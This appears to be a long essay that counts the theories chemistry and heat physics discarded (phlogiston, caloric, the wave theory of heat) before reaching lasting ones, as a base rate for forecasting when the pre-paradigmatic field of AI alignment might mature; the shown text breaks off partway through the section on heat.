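# How many frameworks sciences went through before a workable theory, and what this says about AI alignment

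## What is being counted and why anyone asks

Researchers often describe AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, as pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and describes a field that lacks agreed concepts, methods and model solutions. Many established sciences were once pre-paradigmatic, and several adopted and discarded one or more general theories before they reached one that lasted. People who describe alignment this way want to know how long such periods last. One way to find out is to count the theories that other fields went through and the years this took.

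It is debatable whether the label fits, but many people who use it take it to imply a prediction. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition by the research group Dovetail, applies the word to alignment in general and to agent foundations, the branch in which the group works. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post, reads the phrase as implying that alignment will one day have a clear paradigm. The essay *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* goes further, saying that new fields normally move from speculation through a pre-paradigmatic stage to respectability. A fair test of how often this happens would have to include the fields that never became respectable.

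*Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses the same idea more pessimistically. Doctors who believed in the four humours could have made many plans against rabies, and none would have worked, whereas modern doctors treat it easily if they see the patient soon after the bite. The page likens the current state of alignment to medicine under the humours theory. If this is right, when the field matures matters a great deal, because work done before then may provide little protection.

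*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of alignment as ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Day-to-day research includes training models on people's judgements of their answers, making them robust to unusual inputs, studying their internal workings and testing them after release. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals under the one name: that a system reliably does the task its user sets, that it does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable future system does not pursue aims of its own and seize control. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people worried about a takeover, and other researchers then took it up for other purposes. The ideals can conflict.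 A model that invents fewer facts is better at its tasks, but someone who fears a takeover may object to any gain in competence without specific safeguards. The definition above is closest to the ideal of reliable task performance and covers much of the worry about takeover, but it omits most of the social ideal. A theory that solved one of these problems might not help with another.

Few people seem to have tried to predict when alignment will be solved. *Safety timelines*, a post from the organisation Apart Research, describes a meeting in London in the summer of 2022 where fourteen people discussed AI safety. They drew on a whiteboard the years in which they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and then tried to do the same for a solution to alignment. According to the post, very few had ever analysed the second question, and the estimates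 of those few ended at 2037. If artificial general intelligence comes before a solution, its makers will have to control it without a settled theory.

A commenter on the post suggested fixing this by finding past research efforts that were about as applied, conceptual, mathematical and well funded as alignment, and using how long they took as a starting point for forecasts. The commenter had in mind public records of grants from American science agencies, but conceded that a grant is more like a single sub-question of alignment than the whole field. Histories of whole sciences are closer in scale, but there are far fewer of them and they aren't a random sample.

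The commenter was asking for a *base rate*, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but the customer asks ten neighbours who had similar work done and eight of them waited more than ten weeks. The base rate for waiting that long is eight in ten, and the ten neighbours' kitchens are the *reference class*, the past cases the customer treats as comparable. If the customer had asked only people in old houses with bad plumbing, the rate might have been ten in ten, and there is no rule for choosing the correct set of neighbours.

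One of those kitchens still has no sink after twenty weeks. Its owner can say only that the job will take more than twenty weeks, but leaving it out would make builders look faster than they are. A science that still has no workable theory poses the same problem and is called an *unsettled case* in this report. The amount of labour also matters, since ten weeks with four builders is a bigger job than ten weeks with one. Research labour is measured here in *researcher-years*, where one researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year.

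### Kuhn's model of scientific change

Kuhn's sequence begins with competing schools. He writes that before Newton, no single view of light was generally accepted. Some writers thought light was particles given off by objects, some a change in the medium between object and eye, and others an interaction between that medium and something the eye sends out. Each school favoured the observations its theory explained best. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and authors argued with rival schools in their books as much as they examined nature. Kuhn insists that they were scientists, though he calls the sum of their work "something less than science".

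Eventually one school wins, as happened in the study of electricity. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, some treated the two as equally basic, and others thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. Several of this last group tried to bottle the fluid, and their attempts produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge, in 1745 and 1746. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than any other argument to make his fluid theory the field's first *paradigm*, an achievement that gives a community model problems and solutions. His theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it only had to seem better than its competitors. At some point between 1740 and 1780, electricians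 began to take the foundations of their field for granted.

Kuhn calls the work that follows *normal science*. Researchers solve puzzles that the paradigm defines, confident that solutions exist, and they write short articles for colleagues, whereas their predecessors wrote books for anyone interested. Eventually they meet an *anomaly*, a result that violates expectation. Most anomalies do not damage the paradigm. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself.

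An anomaly that resists the field's best people can bring on a *crisis*, in which researchers patch the theory in different ways until they no longer agree on what it is. Kuhn describes three ways a crisis can end. The old theory may turn out to handle the problem, researchers may leave the problem for a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate may appear and start a battle over its acceptance. If the new candidate wins, it replaces the old theory, which Kuhn calls a *scientific revolution*. He adds that scientists do not give up a paradigm, even when evidence contradicts it, until they have another to put in its place.

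Kuhn gave a rough length for only one stretch of this sequence, from the breakdown of an old paradigm to the statement of a new theory. This took no more than a decade or two before Lavoisier's chemistry and Einstein's relativity, but longer before Copernicus's astronomy, the third of the crises he examined most closely. He called the earlier stretch, from competing schools to a first paradigm, "extraordinarily arduous" and gave examples from antiquity to the twentieth century. A pre-paradigmatic field is on that earlier stretch, so the encouraging figure of ten or twenty years does not apply to it.

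A field can also acquire its first paradigm long before it has a theory that lasts. Newton's *Opticks* gave eighteenth-century physicists a paradigm in which light consisted of material particles. Nineteenth-century physicists replaced the particles with waves, and twentieth-century physicists replaced the waves with photons, which behave in some respects like particles and in others like waves. Optics had agreed concepts, methods and model solutions throughout these changes. Alignment could likewise acquire a paradigm quite soon and still be generations from a theory reliable enough to stake much on.

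The word "paradigm" is also a poor unit for counting. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, found at least twenty-two different uses of it in Kuhn's book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn attributed most of these to stylistic inconsistencies but kept two distinct senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a community of specialists shares, including its laws, models, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solved problem that students learn from and imitate. The two senses can give different totals for the same period. For example, chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the working tools that came from Dalton's atomic theory but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

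Revolutions also vary in size, which makes them hard to count. Kuhn allowed that one might take place in a community of fewer than twenty-five people and pass unnoticed outside it, so the number of revolutions in chemistry depends on how small a community one examines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, critics complain that he posited more revolutions than he needed to, while other scholars doubt that any revolution in his strict sense ever happened. In the 1969 postscript, Kuhn also withdrew the idea that the early schools lack paradigms. He decided that they have paradigms, but of a kind that does not yet permit steady puzzle-solving. Taken literally, that makes "pre-paradigmatic" a misnomer, although the condition it describes is real.

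### The counting rules

No published study seems to have counted discarded theories across several sciences to make a forecast about another, so the counts in the following sections are original. They come from applying the rules below to historians' accounts, and another reader of the same accounts could reasonably reach different numbers.

This report counts *frameworks*. A framework is a general account of what a class of phenomena consists of, which researchers use to choose problems and explain results. The idea that electricity is a fluid is a framework, and the number of fluids is a detail within it. Franklin's theory had one fluid, and in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two. Kuhn reports that electricians soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, though they stayed divided.

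The count ends at a *workable theory*, meaning one that lets specialists predict and design within a stated domain, and whose core later researchers have extended and not discarded. This is a lower bar than final truth. Having an end point at all departs from Kuhn, who compared the growth of science to evolution without a set goal. Engineers still design antennas with the wave theory of electromagnetism, so by this definition optics reached a workable theory in the nineteenth century, after discarding one framework, Newton's particle theory of light. The count rises to two if the theory's core includes the ether, the medium in which physicists of that century thought the waves travelled.

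This report needs two counts because rival frameworks differ so much in influence. The *strict count* covers frameworks that guided a research community's work and were discarded or outgrown before the workable theory. The *loose count* adds published rivals and major variants that never guided a whole community. The optical schools before Newton belong only in the loose count, as would Symmer's second fluid in a count for electricity.

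Dates need the same care. Kuhn's chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* shows how hard it is to date even the discovery of a single gas. Lavoisier described oxygen in 1775 as "the air itself entire" and only in 1776 and 1777 came to see what the gas was, and even then he wrongly believed that it contained a "principle of acidity". Adoption is also hard to date. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* argues that the switch to Lavoisier's chemistry was slower and less unanimous than historians once claimed. *Alignment's phlogiston*, a post that supports comparing alignment to early chemistry, still objects to breaking a scientific revolution down into a series of discoveries. The objection is fair, and the best available answer is to use several dates and state what each one marks.

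The *founding date* is the year the first framework began to guide a field's work. If no framework did, it is the year someone posed the problem. The *settling date* is the year someone stated the workable theory in full. The *acceptance date* is the approximate year by which most specialists had adopted that theory.

An invented case shows how much the count depends on these choices. In 1800 a guild offers a prize for explaining why bronze bells crack. By 1810 nearly everyone studying the problem works from the idea that trapped air weakens the metal. In 1820 a foundry publishes a variant in which only air near the rim does harm, and in 1825 a chemist blames impure tin, but most researchers accept neither idea. By 1830 researchers have abandoned trapped air for damp moulds. In 1860 an engineer publishes a theory of uneven cooling that lets founders calculate a safe shape, and by 1885 most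 specialists accept it. The founding date is 1810, the strict count is two (air and damp), and the loose count, which adds the rim variant and impure tin, is four.

| Period measured | Years | Years per framework, strict count | Years per framework, loose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding to settling, 1810–1860 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Founding to acceptance, 1810–1885 | 75 | 37.5 | 18.75 |

The slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by a factor of three, even though the bells are the same throughout. Counting from the prize in 1800 would add ten years to both periods. A historian who saw the damp theory as a reworking of the air theory would reduce the strict count to one.

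Suppose a researcher works in another field, founded ten years ago, and has only the bell curves to go by. She should expect a workable theory in about forty years, or in about sixty-five if she means one that most of her colleagues accept. If her field has already discarded one framework, the strict count leaves one more to discard and the loose count leaves three.

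## Combustion: from phlogiston to oxygen

Combustion is a good first case because chemists shared one framework, phlogiston, and replaced it with a theory that has lasted, Antoine Lavoisier's account of burning as combination with oxygen. Counting the frameworks is still harder than it looks, because by the 1780s nearly every leading defender of phlogiston had his own version, and Lavoisier's theory contained serious mistakes.

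### Sulphur, phlogiston and the weight problem

Many alchemists thought things burn because they contain a principle of inflammability. They called it sulphur but meant something more general than the yellow mineral. Seventeenth-century French textbooks listed it as an ingredient of matter, along with mercury, salt, earth and water. As Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) explain in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, writers on chemistry usually picked their own sets of principles, and nobody could break real substances down into any of them.

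In 1669 the German physician and alchemist Johann Joachim Becher proposed that substances burn because they contain a "fatty earth". Georg Ernst Stahl adopted Becher's principles, renamed the fatty earth phlogiston, from the Greek for "combustible", and from 1697 made it part of a general system of chemistry. The English physician John Mayow had already come closer to the modern view in 1674, when he argued that air contains "nitro-aerial" particles that fire and breathing both use up. His work fell into obscurity, partly, in Blumenthal and Ladyman's view, because of the prestige of Stahl's theory.

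Phlogiston was popular for good reasons. Allchin, in *Rekindling Phlogiston*, sets out how it joined three processes that look quite different:

- Burning: charcoal → ash + phlogiston
- Roasting or rusting: metal → calx + phlogiston
- Smelting: calx + phlogiston from charcoal → metal

A calx, now called an oxide, is the crumbly substance left behind when a metal rusts or is roasted. Stahl thought the metal was a compound and the calx one of its ingredients, the reverse of the modern view. He had experiments to support this. An ash forms on molten tin, but stirring in a little oil, pitch or animal fat turns the ash back into tin. These additives all burn, so Stahl inferred that they gave their phlogiston to the ash. The theory also explained why a flame in a closed vessel soon goes out. He thought air could hold only so much phlogiston and that plants removed it from the atmosphere.

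However, if roasting drives phlogiston out of a metal, the calx should weigh no more than the metal did, but it weighs more. Chemists had known this about some metals long before Stahl. Robert Boyle thought that particles of fire passed through the glass vessel and lodged in the metal. Stahl rejected this and suggested, among other things, that a calx is heavier because it is denser, although Boyle had known that it is less dense. In 1764 a French chemist named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston has a natural lightness, so that a body gets heavier by losing it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in gravity would oppose him.

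In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau, who was trying to save phlogiston, showed that metals in general gain weight in this way. By 1786 he had changed sides, and he wrote that the attempts to perfect the system "had insensibly prepared its ruin" (quoted in Blumenthal and Ladyman 2018, *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*).

### Lavoisier's mercury experiment

Lavoisier heard about Guyton's work early in 1772 and began burning phosphorus and sulphur under an inverted glass. Both gained weight, and the volume of air in the glass shrank. He deposited three sealed notes with the French Academy, and *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes how he moved away from phlogiston in them. He first proposed that burning phosphorus absorbs air, then added that it also releases phlogiston, and finally suggested that air alone could account for the whole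 process. By 1774 he had shown that metals heated in closed vessels gain about as much weight as the air loses.

Lavoisier still had to find out what the metals were taking from the air. Mercury was ideal for this because its red calx turns back into metal when heated strongly, without charcoal, which was thought to supply phlogiston. He put four ounces of mercury into a flask whose long, bent neck opened under a bell jar. The jar stood in a trough of mercury, which kept outside air out. The flask and jar together held about 50 cubic inches of air. He kept the mercury in the flask close to boiling for twelve days. Red specks appeared on the second day and multiplied for several days more. At the end he had 45 grains of red calx and only 42 or 43 cubic inches of air. Animals suffocated in the remaining air within seconds, and a lighted taper went out at once.

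Lavoisier then heated the calx more strongly in a small retort. It yielded 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of oxygen, a gas in which a taper burned with dazzling brightness. When he mixed this gas with the 42 cubic inches of stale air, he got something very like ordinary air. The weights agree as well. The calx lost 3½ grains in turning back into mercury, and at Lavoisier's figure of about half a grain per cubic inch, the gas would weigh between 3½ and 4 grains. His published account is tidier than the work behind it because, as he acknowledged, he combined the results of two or three runs.

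The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had prepared oxygen by 1772, before Lavoisier did, and the English clergyman Joseph Priestley obtained it from mercury calx in the mid-1770s. Priestley called it "dephlogisticated air" because he believed it contained little phlogiston and could therefore absorb a lot, which made things burn well in it. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that the name did not fit his experiment, because he had filled his vessel with mercury and there was no air in it to lose phlogiston.

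### The rival phlogiston theories

Chemists who kept phlogiston now also had to account for the new gases and the weights, and they did so in different ways. In 1784 the German chemist Johann Christian Wiegleb listed eight opinions about what phlogiston was, including an earth, pure fire, a mixture of air and fire, and "inflammable air" (hydrogen). Blumenthal and Ladyman find that each of the main revisions either reached a dead end or had features that even other supporters of phlogiston rejected.

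| Chemist | Proposal | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Wilhelm Scheele, 1777 | Oxygen and phlogiston combine to form heat, which escapes through glass | Neither ingredient passes through glass, and burning in a closed vessel does not change the total weight |
| Pierre-Joseph Macquer, 1778 | Phlogiston is the matter of light, and metals absorb air when they roast | Focused light does not affect substances in the same way as burning them with charcoal |
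| Richard Kirwan, 1782–1789 | Phlogiston is hydrogen, and all metals and fuels contain it. With oxygen it forms water at high temperatures and carbon dioxide at lower ones | He could find no clear experiment in which hydrogen and oxygen formed carbon dioxide |
| Henry Cavendish, 1784 | Water is an element. Hydrogen is water plus phlogiston, and oxygen is water minus phlogiston | His account of water conflicted with his account of acids |
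| Joseph Priestley, 1788 | Hydrogen is water plus phlogiston, and oxygen is water plus a "principle of acidity" | Nobody could isolate either principle, and he added assumptions until almost no result could count against him |
| Friedrich Gren, 1788 | Phlogiston has negative weight, and solids never absorb air | A physicist's objections made him give up negative weight, and other chemists kept obtaining oxygen from mercury calx |

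Cavendish's theory has the best modern defender, the philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* and finds no contradictions in the theory. Blumenthal and Ladyman find several by translating "adding phlogiston" into Lavoisier's terms. When Cavendish described a calx turning into metal, adding phlogiston was equivalent to removing oxygen and adding water, but when he described nitric acid turning into nitrogen, it was equivalent to removing both. In other changes among the nitrogen compounds, it was equivalent to removing only oxygen or only water. The theory works well enough for metals alone, but one substance could hardly have all four effects. Cavendish owned a very accurate balance, and weighing the ingredients and products in his work on nitric acid would have exposed the problem, but he reported only their volumes.

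The decisive evidence came from Cavendish, who in 1781 exploded hydrogen with oxygen and obtained water, with no loss of weight. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of the two gases. This let him explain a 1783 experiment by Priestley that had seemed to strongly support phlogiston. Priestley had heated lead calx in hydrogen, and as the gas disappeared the calx turned to lead, apparently by absorbing phlogiston. Lavoisier replied that oxygen from the calx had combined with the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had not noticed the water because he had collected his gases over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found it.

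In a public demonstration in 1785, Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel full of iron filings and collected hydrogen at the other end. He announced that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen. Many supporters of phlogiston doubted such precision, and they were right to, since the modern figure is about 0.888. But he correctly concluded that water is a compound.

Kirwan held out longer than most. He defended phlogiston in a 1787 book, which Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated into French so that her husband and his allies could answer it chapter by chapter. In 1791 he wrote that he was laying down his arms and abandoning phlogiston.

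### How well 1789 serves as the settling date

Lavoisier stated his theory in full in the *Traité élémentaire de chimie* (Elementary Treatise of Chemistry) of 1789. In it, metals are elements, calxes are compounds of metals with oxygen, and an element is any substance that chemists have not yet managed to break down.

Lavoisier's theory was wrong about acids. He thought that every acid contains oxygen, so he gave it a name that means "acid-former". He had good evidence, since the acids of sulphur, phosphorus, carbon and nitrogen all seemed to contain oxygen, and where one element formed several acids, the one with more oxygen was stronger. But in 1789 his close ally Claude-Louis Berthollet concluded that prussic acid (now hydrogen cyanide) contains none. Lavoisier was so sure that muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid) contained oxygen that he listed the supposed remainder as an element. Humphry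 Davy later argued, correctly, that this acid consists only of hydrogen and chlorine.

Lavoisier's account of burning also had exceptions. In 1790 Johann Friedrich Westrumb showed that many substances burn in chlorine, so burning does not always require oxygen. Lavoisier also thought the heat of a fire came out of oxygen gas as caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, but gunpowder burns with no oxygen gas around it.

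Historians disagree about how much of the theory survived these problems. Kusch describes an exchange in which Robert Siegfried judged that Lavoisier's central assumptions had proved false by about 1815, and Carleton Perrin replied that the chemistry of 1815 had grown out of Lavoisier's without another upheaval. Chang prefers to end the revolution with John Dalton's theory of atoms with definite weights. Dalton began publishing his *New System of Chemical Philosophy* in 1808, so that end date would make the wait 111 years instead of 92.

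When chemistry gained a workable theory of combustion, as defined here, depends largely on the stated domain. 1789 is a fair date for a theory of what substances combine with when they burn, rust or are smelted, and in what weights. Chemists could predict such results from Lavoisier's theory, and later chemists extended its core to chlorine and similar cases without giving up his account of oxygen. But 1789 is much too early for a theory of fire in general, because Lavoisier's theory gave no good account of why a fuel holds energy or how fast it will burn.

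Chemists worked out much of the answer about speed in the 1920s and 1930s. Nikolai Semenov in Leningrad and Cyril Hinshelwood in Oxford showed that many explosions are branching chain reactions. In a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, a hydrogen atom can split an oxygen molecule, leaving two reactive fragments in place of one, and these go on to produce more. The mixture explodes if the fragments multiply faster than they disappear, for instance by sticking to the walls of the vessel. This explains why some mixtures are harmless at one pressure and explode at another. It added a mechanism to Lavoisier's chemistry and left his account of the product, water, intact. However, an engineer who needs to prevent explosions might reasonably choose 1934, when Semenov published his book on chain reactions, as the settling date, which would make the wait 237 years.

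### Whether chemists dropped phlogiston too early

In his 2012 book *Is Water H2O?*, which Kusch summarises and criticises, Chang argues that chemists should have kept the phlogiston theory alongside the oxygen theory. According to Chang, both theories were wrong by modern standards and each solved the problems its supporters thought important, so there was no clear reason to keep only one. He holds that science learns most by pursuing several incompatible approaches at once. He also suggests that phlogiston could have led physicists to energy and electrons sooner.

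This last suggestion has some basis, because chemists now describe smelting as a transfer of electrons to the metal in the ore, and phlogiston was supposed to travel in the same direction. Allchin reports using the old concept to teach such reactions to a class of fifteen- and sixteen-year-olds. He also argues, as some later supporters of phlogiston did at the time, that Lavoisier never properly explained why things can burn at all.

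Kusch objects that there was no single phlogiston system to preserve. The chemists who connected phlogiston with electricity disagreed about what each was. The leading expert on the connection, Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Blumenthal and Ladyman add that chemists had in effect already tried what Chang recommends. Several versions of the phlogiston theory developed side by side for a quarter of a century, and they became less successful as the evidence grew.

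They also criticise Chang's attempt to revive Cavendish's idea that hydrogen is water plus phlogiston, with electrons in the role of phlogiston. Water and electrons do yield hydrogen when a current passes through water, but they also yield hydroxide ions. Chang treats these as a by-product, although they make up more than 90 per cent of the products by weight.

The critics have the stronger case, because phlogiston's likeness to electrons is visible only in hindsight, and a chemist in 1790 could not have known which of half a dozen versions of phlogiston to keep. But Chang is right that the change to oxygen left real questions about energy unanswered.

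### The count for combustion

Chang argues that the switch was slow, listing more than twenty chemists who resisted Lavoisier's theory or accepted only part of it. Kusch notes that three of them were dead by 1786 and that another, Berthollet, was one of Lavoisier's closest allies. Kusch also cites Perrin's figures for France, where 45 authors had accepted the theory's central claims by 1789, another 24 declared their support during the 1790s, and only 6 kept resisting.

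German chemists took longer to accept Lavoisier's theory. Several claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier must have used old samples that had absorbed water. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin repeated the experiment in front of more than a dozen witnesses, using some calx his opponents had sent him, and obtained oxygen. By 1796 most German chemists had changed sides or stopped resisting. Priestley, who never gave up phlogiston, wrote that year that few scientific revolutions had been "so great, so sudden, and so general". Blumenthal and Ladyman warn that there was no moment when the whole profession agreed, so 1796 is only an approximate acceptance date.

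The founding date is also debatable. Stahl began publishing on phlogiston in 1697, but some historians cite his 1723 textbook for the theory, and counting from then would shorten the wait to 66 years.

The strict count is one, because Stahl's phlogiston was the only framework that guided chemists' work on combustion in general before Lavoisier. Blumenthal and Ladyman would not call it a single theory after about 1770, since the later versions reliably shared little more than the word "phlogiston". But none of those versions won over the other phlogiston chemists, so I include them only in the loose count. With the sulphur principle, Mayow's particles and the revised theories of Scheele, Macquer, Kirwan, Cavendish, Priestley and Gren, that count is nine. It would be higher if it included every version each man published.

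| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Acceptance date | Founding to settling | Founding to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | 1697 | 1789 | about 1796 | 92 years | about 99 years | 1 | 9 |

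## Heat: from caloric to thermodynamics

The chemists who gave up phlogiston kept caloric, Lavoisier's supposed fluid of heat. Caloric was weightless and nobody could isolate it, but physicists derived several results from it that are still used. By 1850 a lasting theory had replaced it. The number of earlier theories depends on whether one counts a wave theory of heat that most histories leave out.

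The idea that heat is motion is older than caloric. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, traces it from Girolamo Cardano in the sixteenth century to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* of 1620 and to Newton, who thought heat might be a vibration in the small parts of bodies. Boyle argued for it too, although he also believed in particles of fire. Daniel Bernoulli gave the idea a mathematical form in 1738. But none of them could measure how much heat a body held, and most people who used thermometers did not clearly distinguish that amount from the body's temperature.

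### Black's measurements and Lavoisier's fluid

Joseph Black, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, made this distinction between 1756 and 1766. Part of his evidence came from George Martine, a Scottish doctor who found around 1740 that mercury warms about twice as fast as the same volume of water. According to the usual view, it should have warmed thirteen or fourteen times more slowly, because it is that much denser. Black concluded that each substance needs its own amount of heat to warm by one degree, which he called its capacity for heat.

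He also noticed that snow doesn't vanish as soon as the air gets warmer than freezing, though people assumed that ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt. To measure how much heat melting takes, he hung equal weights of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed by about 14°F an hour, and the ice took about ten hours to melt. The ice had therefore absorbed enough heat to warm the same weight of water by 140°F, without getting any warmer. Black called the absorbed heat *latent heat*. As a check, he mixed equal weights of ice and boiling water and got water at 50°F. The boiling water had cooled by 162 degrees and the melted ice had warmed by only 18, so melting had used up the other 144. The average of his two results is within about 2 per cent of the modern value.

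Black was inclined to think heat was a substance, but he insisted that one could measure it without knowing what it was. His assistant William Irvine rejected the idea that heat becomes hidden when ice melts. He argued that water has a larger capacity for heat than ice, as a wider jar needs more water to reach the same level. His theory let chemists calculate the temperature at which a body would contain no heat at all. Two of their estimates, about −1400°F and −1500°F, agreed quite well, but only by luck, and both were far below absolute zero, which is about −460°F.

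Lavoisier came to the idea that heat is a fluid by asking how air could become fixed in a solid that took up six hundred times less space. Morris's *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory* (1972) describes the 1772 manuscript in which Lavoisier raised this question. He answered that air is a compound of some base and the matter of fire, and that it condenses when the fire leaves. He therefore thought the heat of burning came from the air, not the fuel. The name *calorique* for this matter of fire dates from 1787.

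Many supporters of caloric thought its particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter. Adding caloric would push the particles of a body apart, so that it expanded, melted and then turned to vapour. In the winter of 1782–83 Lavoisier and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace measured the heat from hot metals, chemical reactions and a guinea pig by finding how much ice it melted. Like nearly everyone at the time, including people who thought heat was motion, they assumed the total amount of heat never changes.

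### What caloric predicted

The best-known success of caloric theory concerned the speed of sound. Newton had calculated a speed of 979 feet per second from the pressure and density of air, but experiments gave about 1,142. He tried to close the gap by supposing that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly (Finn, *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, 1964). Nobody did much better for a century. Leonhard Euler, one of the best mathematicians of the age, admitted in 1759 that the cause was unknown.

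Laplace had found it by 1802. Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. Laplace argued that squeezing air brings out its latent caloric, which warms it, and that the vibrations are too fast for this heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the sound travels faster. In modern notation:

- Newton: speed = √(*p*/*ρ*)
- Laplace: speed = √(*γp*/*ρ*)

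Here *p* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* is its density. The new term, *γ*, is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. In *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816), Laplace took *γ* to be 1.5. He multiplied Newton's speed, 282 metres per second in the conditions he considered, by √1.5 and got about 345, compared with the 337 that the French Academy had measured.

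This agreement owed a lot to luck. Laplace had no direct measurement of *γ*, so he inferred it from an experiment in which air at 36 per cent higher pressure gave off 24 per cent more heat, dividing 36 by 24. Finn points out that the second figure should also have been 36. Laplace's method would then have made *γ* equal to 1 and left Newton's answer unchanged. Laplace also revised his account of caloric several times in twenty years, and fitted the same faulty data into two different theories. But in 1823 he used a direct measurement of *γ*, about 1.37, and got 338 metres per second against a newly measured 341. This calculation hardly depended on what heat was, and physicists still use his formula.

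### Rumford's cannon and Carnot's engine

Some of the best evidence against caloric was by then 25 years old. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, an American-born soldier and physicist, was supervising the boring of cannon in Munich when he noticed how hot the guns and the metal chips became. A supporter of caloric could explain this by saying that cutting metal into chips lowers its capacity for heat and so forces some of the heat out. Rumford tested this explanation in *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat* (1798). He dropped equal weights of hot chips and hot sawn strips into equal amounts of cold water, and both warmed the water by the same amount.

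Rumford then pressed a blunt borer against the inside of a brass cylinder with a force of about 10,000 pounds, enclosed the cylinder in a box of water and had horses turn it 32 times a minute. The water started at 60°F and boiled after two and a half hours, and the metal showed no sign of running out of heat. Rumford argued that a body could not supply a substance without limit, so heat had to be something else, and the only thing he could think of was motion.

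Physicists had good reasons not to abandon caloric immediately after this experiment and one by Humphry Davy, who melted ice by rubbing two pieces together. *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) summarises the usual story, in which the two experiments destroyed the basis of the caloric theory and physicists then took half a century to act on them. One reason to wait was that the sun's heat crosses empty space, where there seemed to be nothing that could move. Rumford also admitted that he was "very far from pretending to know" how the motion worked. He gave no figure for how much heat a given amount of work produces, so he could not replace the calculations that caloric made possible.

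Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, made the most important of these calculations in 1824. He wanted to know how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. He compared a steam engine to a waterwheel, with caloric doing work as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser and none of it being lost. He concluded that the most work an engine can get from that heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. The best possible engine is reversible, meaning it can run backwards and use the same work to carry the same caloric back up.

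Carnot argued that no engine can get more work from the same heat than a reversible engine running between the same boiler and condenser. Suppose a reversible engine gets 30 units of work from 100 units of caloric, and another engine gets 40. Thirty of those 40 units could drive the reversible engine backwards, returning all 100 units of caloric to the boiler. That would leave ten units of work with no other change, which Carnot thought was impossible. His conclusion is correct, though his proof depends on the false assumption that the condenser receives as much heat as the boiler gives out.

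### The wave theory of heat

Caloric was most popular around 1825, according to Brush's *The Wave Theory of Heat* (1970). Within ten years most physicists had turned against it, but they did not adopt Rumford's view. They came to believe that heat consists of vibrations in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

Physicists who concluded that heat was a wave had two reasons. Around 1830 the Italian physicist Macedonio Melloni used a very sensitive electrical detector to study radiant heat, the kind felt at a distance from a fire. He and others showed that it behaves like light in every way they could test. It reflects, bends when it enters glass or crystal, and can be polarised. Meanwhile, physicists had given up Newton's particles of light in favour of waves, so if heat was the same sort of thing as light, it was a wave too. Before 1820 the same likeness had been an argument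 for caloric, because most physicists still thought light was made of particles.

Carnot had already reasoned this way in private notes. He asked whether the motion of radiant heat could produce matter and answered that it could produce only motion. He died of cholera in 1832 without publishing the notes.

The change from caloric to a wave theory of heat was easy, because a physicist could treat caloric as the ether and say that heat was the vibration of this fluid instead of the amount of it. This kept many of the old explanations. But the wave theory had an obvious difficulty with heat inside solids. A wave of sound or light moves on and leaves the medium behind it at rest, whereas a poker with one end in the fire stays hottest at that end while the warmth spreads slowly along it.

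The French physicist André-Marie Ampère proposed an answer in 1832 and again in 1835. He pictured atoms vibrating about fixed positions in the ether and passing their motion to one another through it. He measured this motion by its *vis viva*, an early forerunner of energy, and assumed that it flows between neighbouring groups of atoms in proportion to the difference between them. In a row of such groups, if *E*ₙ is the vis viva of group *n* and *k* is a constant, then:

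rate of change of *E*ₙ = *k*(*E*ₙ₋₁ − 2*E*ₙ + *E*ₙ₊₁)

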